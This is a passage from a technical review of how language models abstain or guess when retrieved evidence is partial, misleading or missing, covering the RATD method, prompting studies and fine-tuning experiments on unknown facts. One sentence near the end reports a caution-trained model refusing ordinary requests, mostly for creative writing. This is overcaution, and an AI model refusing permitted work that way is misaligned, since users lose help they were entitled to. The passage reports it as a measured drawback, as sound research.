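The third remedy told the model to choose "Not enough information to tell" if the page named only a broad category. Abstention rose by 15.2 points on pages that named only the family, but also by 14.0 points on pages that named neither the family nor the exact name, and by 9.1 points on pages that gave the exact name, where right answers fell by 6.3 points. OLMo 2 abstained far more on every kind of page, while Granite hardly changed. The instruction seems to have made models less likely to answer in general, without making them better at recognising when a detail was missing.

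Family names reduced abstention by 17 to 18 points for families of 20 members or fewer, and by 6.5 points, which could be due to chance, for larger families. Models may treat a narrow category as almost an answer.

All of these models date from 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters, so the experiments do not show whether a much larger or newer model would also guess from a family name.

### Telling models to abstain

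Telling a model to abstain works very well when the evidence is simply absent. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In the "missing" condition, the models received five passages that ranked highly in the search but did not contain the answer. Models told to abstain if the context was insufficient answered at most 1% of these questions.

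In the "misleading" condition, one of the five passages supported a false answer. For example, Setiawan replaced the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer in a passage about who sang a song. With the same instruction, models answered 41.6% of these questions on average, and 63% of their answers repeated the false name. Two further checks compared the context with what the model remembered:

| Method | Answered with misleading context | Answered with supportive context | Right answers lost with supportive context |
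|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Told to abstain if the context is not enough | 41.6% | 79.3% | – |
| Told to reason about this first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if the remembered answer differs | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts the remembered answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column shows how many times the model abstained on questions it had answered correctly under the simple instruction. The memory checks prevented most of the errors but also discarded a third to a half of the right answers, because small models' memories are unreliable.

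A misleading passage like this counts as sufficient context rather than partial evidence. The instruction was only to judge whether the context was sufficient, so a model that answers from the passage has followed the instruction.

Models seem to notice missing evidence far more reliably when all of it is missing than when only one piece is. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested 12 open models that were told to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 questions with insufficient contexts. Many of these contexts contained part of the evidence, because the researchers had replaced one necessary passage and kept the others, or used datasets with similar gaps. The comparison is with Setiawan's study, which removed every gold passage but also used different prompts and models.

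Model size made little difference to how often Qwen3 answered questions with insufficient contexts. The 600-million-parameter version answered 53.7% of them, and the 32-billion-parameter version answered 48.7%. The larger version refused fewer questions with sufficient contexts, 11.7% compared with 29.7%. These figures don't measure correctness, so some of the answers may have been right.

Chen, Hua and Xiao also gave a frontier model pairs of sufficient and insufficient contexts and asked whether the evidence was enough. It rated the sufficient context higher in 78.4% of pairs, where chance is 50%. Their own scorer, built from three small components, reached 83.7%. Recognising a near miss is therefore difficult even for a large model with no other task. Tests that use unrelated questions as the unanswerable ones hide this difficulty. On SQuAD 2.0, counting the words that a question shares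 with the passage distinguished answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time, but from near misses written by people only 57.3% of the time.

Training models to reason can make them abstain less. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some whose context lacked a necessary detail. One question was how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no weight given for the dog. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained at nearly the same rate. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They often invented the missing detail, and sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. The models date from 2024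 and early 2025, and developers have changed their training methods since, so the results may not hold for the best models of late 2026.

### Questions with several parts

A context can also answer one part of a question but not another. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) ran a small pilot with three-part questions, such as whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the applicant needs, and whether a 70% average is enough. The reference material covered one, two or all three parts.

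Mohammadi tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. With no instruction about how to use the material, they made unsupported claims about 71% and 90% of the uncovered parts, respectively. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material and point out any gaps reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. A similar instruction failed in Rayeed and colleagues' experiments. Llama 3.1 8B is as old and as small as the models in those experiments, so the difference may not be due only to newer models following the instruction better. The kind of gap may matter more. An uncovered part has little or no evidence of its own, whereas a family name bears directly on the question and looks like most of an answer.

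Most of the remaining errors exaggerated what the material supported. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became a flat requirement of 6.5, and "many job sites prohibit bots" became "No" when the user asked whether the sites allowed them. The measured error rate depended on the grader. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged an unsupported claim in 2% of its own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, grading the same answers, flagged 17% and 19%. The pilot has only 30 cases, all written by one person. It also counts a true claim as an error if the material does not support it, so it measures how often models go beyond their evidence, not how often they are wrong.

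Mohammadi also describes the Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark, which Zhang and Wu published in 2026. It grades evidence on five levels, one of which is partial support from which a reader can still infer the answer. According to Mohammadi, the main finding is that models answer too often when the evidence conflicts.

### Few possible answers or one exact name

Partial evidence is most useful when a question has few possible answers. If the evidence leaves n equally likely candidates, a guess among them has a 1/n chance of being right. By the earlier threshold rule, guessing is then worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1/(n − 1). For a yes/no question with no evidence, the penalty must be below 1. Evidence for either answer raises this limit.

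Even much stronger evidence may not be enough to justify giving an exact name. Narrowing 1,000 possible diseases to 14, the typical size of a family in Rayeed and colleagues' lists, rules out almost all of them. But if only one of the 14 were correct, a random pick would have a 7% chance of being right, and answering would improve the expected score only if the penalty for a wrong answer were below 0.08.

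Background knowledge improves those odds, since candidates are rarely equally likely. When Rayeed and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B the correct family's list for 410 facts, it picked a right disease 35.9% of the time. Adding the page to the prompt lowered this to 32.4%. Simply choosing the disease with the most PubMed abstracts, without considering the drug at all, was right 46.8% of the time. (A drug often has more than one right disease in a list, so chance is above 7% here.)

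The results on standard datasets fit this account, though not perfectly. With insufficient context, Gemma 27B answered 37.9% of HotpotQA questions correctly, but only 6.9% on FreshQA and 10.1% on MuSiQue. HotpotQA includes yes/no questions and choices between two options, which are easier to guess. Joren and colleagues suggest that its shorter contexts also helped Gemma. GPT-4o, however, did best on MuSiQue, where most questions ask for a particular name or date. MuSiQue contexts often contain most of the chain of facts, so a model that already knows the missing fact can still work out the exact answer.

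When a model cannot work out the exact answer from partial evidence, it can still give a less specific one. Rayeed and colleagues asked 120 of their questions without answer options. No model gave the exact disease from a page that named only the disease family, but between 17.5% and 45.0% of the answers named the family. For example, "hyperlipidemia" is a true and supported answer to the question of what lovastatin treats, and it would be specific enough for many users.

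## Whether training on unsupported answers teaches models to guess

The main criticism of RATD is that it teaches models to guess. Yoran and colleagues filtered their training questions because of this risk, and two of Hartill and colleagues' own results look like guessing.

### The argument

The charge rests on four steps:

1. In some training examples, the target answer is neither in the context nor in the model's parametric knowledge.
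2. The loss still falls when the model gives that answer a higher probability.
3. The model may memorise the fact, but this rarely helps with new questions. What carries over is a habit of producing answers of the right form, such as a person's name after "Who is the spouse of".
4. When a later context lacks the answer, the model produces a plausible name instead of abstaining.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, state the third step formally. They call a question unfamiliar if the model does badly on it before fine-tuning. They propose that fine-tuning teaches one "blind guess" for all such questions, namely the distribution P that minimises

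−Σ ln P(aᵢ),

where the sum runs over the targets aᵢ of the unfamiliar examples. The sum is smallest when P matches how often each answer occurs among those targets.

Researchers trained Llama 2 7B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the target answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C, whichever letter was right.

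The first step applies least well to RATD. Many retrieved contexts contain the answer or some evidence for it, and a guess based on evidence is not blind. The chance that a blind guess is right also depends on the number of possible answers. Three of the seven RATD question sets have only two possible answers, and QASC offers a list of options. HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue often ask for a name or a date, which a blind guess nearly always gets wrong.

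### Calibrated guesses that look certain

Even if a model's probabilities are accurate, users don't see them. Suppose the question is where someone was born and the context doesn't contain the answer. A well-calibrated model might give London 3% and spread the other 97% over thousands of places. The user reads only "London", just as if the context had stated it. The model would output "I don't know" instead only if that response had a probability above 3%, which is very unlikely if it is never a target in training.

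A few abstention examples could change this. Suppose that a share u of the examples in some group has abstention as the target, and that the commonest answer accounts for a share p of the rest. If the model cannot tell the examples apart, abstention becomes its most probable output when

u > (1 − u)p, or u > p/(1 + p).

| Chance that the best guess is right (p) | Share of abstention targets needed (u) |
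|---|---|
| 3% | 2.9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 43% |

In theory, then, a modest number of abstention examples would remove the worst guesses and keep the good ones. But the abstention examples have to resemble the examples whose targets are guesses. If the model can tell the two kinds apart, it can abstain on the first and keep guessing on the second.

### Unanswerable questions in IIRC

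Hartill and colleagues made their "unanswerable" examples from four datasets, three of which also supplied questions for RATD. A question's target could therefore be abstention if the researchers had removed the key text, but the correct answer if the retriever had missed it.

The IIRC test set has 414 unanswerable questions. The table shows the RATD model's F1 scores before and after fine-tuning on IIRC, which was not in its earlier training data.

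| Context | Fine-tuned on IIRC | Unanswerable questions | Answers that are names or phrases | Yes/no answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | No | 92.8 | 59.8 | 57.1 |
| Constructed | Yes | 98.8 | 74.3 | 64.7 |
| Retrieved | No | 2.6 | 48.9 | 68.2 |
| Retrieved | Yes | 69.9 | 44.8 | 57.6 |

With retrieved contexts, the model abstained on only about 11 of the 414. The constructed contexts were much easier to reject. For unanswerable questions, each constructed context combined part of the opening paragraph that IIRC provides with one or two random paragraphs.

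Hartill and colleagues reply that the retrieved text sometimes made a question answerable, but more often only made it appear answerable. One question was which albums ranked above *It Takes a Nation of Millions to Hold Us Back* in *Rolling Stone*'s list of the 500 greatest albums. The retrieved text puts that album at number 48, names the Beatles album at number 1 and lists the artists in the top ten. The model answered "the beatles". Another question was in which direction the Goulburn River flows to Sugarloaf Creek. The text describes the river as flowing north, then west, then north, then west, and the model answered "north west".

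The model based both answers on partial evidence, as RATD is meant to teach, rather than guessing blindly. The dataset's makers had marked the questions as unanswerable, but some of those labels may be wrong for contexts that the makers never saw.

The reply cannot account for most of the failures, because fine-tuning raised the score to 69.9. A suitably trained model could therefore recognise most of these questions as unanswerable, although it may have learned to do so partly from the wording of IIRC's questions. With retrieved contexts, however, fine-tuning lowered scores by 4.1 points on names and phrases and by 10.6 on yes/no questions, perhaps because the model now abstained too often.

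It is less clear that RATD caused the failure, because Hartill and colleagues give no breakdown by answer type for the 79-task model. Its overall score of 23.8 allows a rough check, since unanswerable questions make up 32% of the test. If the 79-task model had abstained correctly on 22.6% of them instead of 2.6%, it would have averaged only about 24 on the answerable questions, where the RATD model averaged 36. A gap that wide seems unlikely, so the 79-task model probably failed to abstain on most of the unanswerable questions too.

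On development sets with constructed contexts, adding RATD lowered correct abstention from 83.5% to 76.9% for questions from HotpotQA, Hover and the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and from 96.6% to 95.6% for MuSiQue. The overall score on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 66.2% to 67.4%. RATD may have weakened abstention somewhat, but the model still abstained on most contexts that resembled its "unanswerable" examples.

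### Answers copied from MuSiQue

The clearest sign of guessing is on MuSiQue, the only test dataset that also supplied RATD examples. The first row of the table is from the original paper, and the clearest source for the second row is Hartill's thesis. The last column is the sum of the RATD scores and the reported gains.

| Context | No RATD | RATD | RATD without MuSiQue | RATD with filtered MuSiQue |
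|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 60.8 | 43.8 | 62.4 | 54.4 |
| Retrieved | 24.3 | 22.2 | 28.2 | 25.2 |

The model lost 17 points on contexts that included the gold paragraphs, so it was guessing even when it could have read the answer. Hartill and colleagues examined 1,670 answers with an F1 score of zero and found that 716 (43%) exactly matched an answer from the MuSiQue training set. For "Who is the spouse of the Green performer?", the model answered "anna gordy gaye", which was the target for several training questions beginning "Who is the spouse of". MuSiQue's training and evaluation sets share no answers, so a copied answer is always wrong. Some of the 716 matches may be coincidences, and the paper gives no equivalent count for the 79-task model.

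Memorising answers is unusually effective in training on MuSiQue, because its 19,938 training questions have only 2,057 different answers and questions with the same answer tend to have similar wording. With retrieved contexts, the RATD model got 74.4% of the questions held back from the training set exactly right, but its F1 score on the official test questions was 22.2. Hartill and colleagues chose the final version of each model by its average score on development sets that included those held-back questions, which would have favoured versions that memorised answers.

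*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a related finding from other researchers that after a model learns new facts, it assigns a higher probability to the names in their answers, even in irrelevant contexts.

Hartill and colleagues argue that the dataset is at fault. Leaving the MuSiQue examples out of RATD fully restored performance and had little effect on other datasets. Keeping only examples with unique answers restored 10.6 of the 17 points lost with gold contexts, and more than the full loss with retrieved contexts. They conclude that the method is robust if developers allow for such biases when choosing examples. The results partly support this, but filtering for unique answers removed about 90% of the MuSiQue examples and still left the model 6.4 points worse with gold contexts than without RATD. Other datasets with open-ended answers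 may cause milder versions of the same problem that nobody has looked for.

### Fine-tuning Mistral 7B

Joren and colleagues tested more directly how training targets affect abstention. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct on 2,000 questions with their contexts, separately for MuSiQue and HotpotQA. One version kept every correct answer as the target, whether or not the context was sufficient. Another changed 400 randomly chosen targets to "I don't know". A third also changed 400 targets to "I don't know", but only for questions whose context the classifier had labelled insufficient. The table shows percentages of 500 test questions.

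| Training | MuSiQue: right | MuSiQue: abstained | MuSiQue: wrong | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: abstained | HotpotQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, tested without context | 6.6 | 29.8 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 7.6 | 60.4 |
| None, tested with context | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| All targets are answers | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 56.6 |
| "I don't know" for a random 20% | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 | 41.6 | 0.8 | 57.6 |
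| "I don't know" for 20%, all insufficient | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

When all the training targets were answers, the model stopped abstaining. On MuSiQue, right answers rose by 2.6 points and wrong ones by 9.2. On HotpotQA, right answers fell. Models trained with "I don't know" targets still rarely abstained, on at most 11 questions in 500, and all of them gave fewer right answers than the original model.

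Part of the explanation may be that most insufficient contexts still had answers as their targets. If HotpotQA's usual rate applies, about 1,120 of the 2,000 training contexts were insufficient. Changing the targets for 400 of them left about 720 that trained the model to answer without enough evidence.

Even so, the formula above suggests that the model should have abstained far more often. Abstention was the target for 36% of insufficient contexts, so the model should have abstained on them whenever its best answer had less than a 56% chance of being right. Either the model could not recognise insufficient contexts or the training was too brief to teach the rule. The training used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, for at most 250 steps.

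The experiment is also a weak test for other reasons. Joren and colleagues report that training was not smooth and that versions saved at different points gave very different results. They kept the version with the most right answers after one or two passes through the data, which favours versions that seldom abstain. Right answers on MuSiQue fell by 8.4 points while abstention rose by only 1 or 2 points, which looks more like a result of unstable training than of increased abstention. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning could probably improve abstention but that finding a reliable method needs more work.

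### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

A separate line of research gives the model no context and studies the effect of training it on facts it has not learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions. They called a fact unknown if the model never produced it in 170 attempts with various prompts, then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data from 0% to 100%.

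The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all and had become worse at other questions. A straight line fitted the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of known facts learned) − 8.3 × (share of unknown facts learned),

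where each share is a fraction of the whole training set. When all the training facts were unknown, accuracy on test facts that the original model had always recalled fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after full training. Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training data, which Gekhman and colleagues take as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of answering without a basis.

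Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same decline in newer Qwen and Llama models but attributed it mostly to something other than a learned habit of guessing. They taught a model which countries invented places belong to. Some places had names like those of real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. If training on unknown answers teaches a model to guess, both kinds should do equal harm. After 10,000 new facts, accuracy on real cities that the model had known fell by 10.3 points with the realistic names and 2.1 with the codes. After a million, it fell by 39 points with the realistic names and at most 4 with the codes.

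The new facts had apparently interfered with stored facts about similar names. In the experiments with real facts, a penalty for drifting from the model's earlier predictions cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

This result weakens the evidence that training on unsupported answers teaches models to guess, but does not refute the claim. Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions that the model could answer before training, so they measure forgetting. The argument about guessing mainly concerns questions that the model could never answer. RATD shows little sign of causing forgetting, although a small model has little knowledge to lose. Without context, the 79-task model answered 8.0% of TriviaQA questions correctly, and the RATD model answered 7.4%.

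Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, come closer to testing whether training on unsupported answers teaches models to guess. They split the target responses in an instruction dataset into separate claims and checked which ones Qwen3-4B could already recall when asked in several ways. They then trained three versions of the model on the same prompts, each with 1,777 ordinary responses and 302 refusals. The training sets differed only in the share of claims in the ordinary responses that the model could already recall. The table shows the results of asking each version for 500 short biographies.

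| Known claims in training | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three versions were trained on the same number of refusals, but the model almost stopped refusing when its other training targets included unknown claims. The version trained on half known claims made 1,589 more supported claims and about 4,000 more unsupported claims than the cautious version. The responses differed somewhat in length, and the experiment used only one model and no retrieved text. Becker and colleagues' main model, which was trained to avoid unknown claims, also showed the usual drawback of caution, refusing 30 of 541 instructions in a general test, mostly requests for creative writing.

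### Incomplete evidence or missing abstention examples

Training can lead a model to guess if the targets include unsupported answers or if they never include abstention. Many experiments change both conditions at once.

The answers-only baseline of Sato and colleagues shows the effect of missing abstention examples alone. It was trained only on contexts sufficient to answer the question, so all its target answers were supported, yet it never abstained. Becker and colleagues kept the number of refusals fixed, which isolates the effect of unsupported target answers.

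Gekhman and colleagues ran two variations that help separate the effects. Removing the unknown facts from the training data prevented most of the decline from long training, but the remaining data did not teach the model to abstain. Keeping those questions but changing their target answers to "I don't know" prevented the fall in accuracy and taught the model to abstain. With half the facts unknown, the original version answered every test question and got 43.0% right at the best stopping point. The relabelled version answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36% of all test questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% for the original. The original's extra answers would be worth having only if the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about a fifth of the credit for a right one.

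| Model and training | Unsupported answers as targets | Abstention as a target | Abstained in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, sufficient contexts only | No | No | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, all targets are answers | Yes | No | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, "I don't know" for some insufficient contexts | Yes | Yes | 2% |
| PaLM 2-S, half of the facts unknown | Yes | No | 0% |
| PaLM 2-S, unknown facts relabelled | No | Yes | 41–44% |
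| Qwen3-4B, half of the claims unknown | Yes | Yes | 3% |
| Qwen3-4B, all claims known | No | Yes | 43% |

The tests differ, so the percentages are not comparable across models. Still, they suggest that a model needs abstention examples to learn to abstain, and that unsupported answers elsewhere in the training data can cancel the effect of those examples. Kang and colleagues show that it also matters which questions have "I don't know" as the target answer. Their model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar if it had been trained to give it for unfamiliar questions, but not if the same number of "I don't know" targets had been assigned to random questions.

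None of these experiments separates partial evidence from no evidence, and RATD depends on that distinction. The closest work on retrieved text is by Thulke and colleagues (2025). Becker and colleagues report that Thulke's team removed training examples whose targets were not faithful to the retrieved context, and that the model's answers became more faithful. But a good inference from partial evidence may also count as unfaithful, so this result does not show whether the model lost useful answers along with bad guesses.

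The missing experiment would compare models trained on three sets of examples, all with retrieved contexts in the same format. Every set would include the same full-evidence examples. The first set would add more full-evidence examples, the second an equal number with partial evidence and the correct answer as the target, and the third an equal number with no evidence and a target answer the model had not learned. Each set would be used with and without a fixed number of abstention examples in the same format. The models would then be tested on unseen questions, with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions counted separately for full, partial and no evidence.

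If training on partial evidence teaches guessing, the second model would abstain less often than the first on contexts with no evidence, even with abstention examples in training. If only training on answers with no evidence teaches guessing, the third model would abstain less often than the first, but the second would not. If the lack of abstention examples is the only cause, all three models would abstain about equally often once those examples were added to their training.
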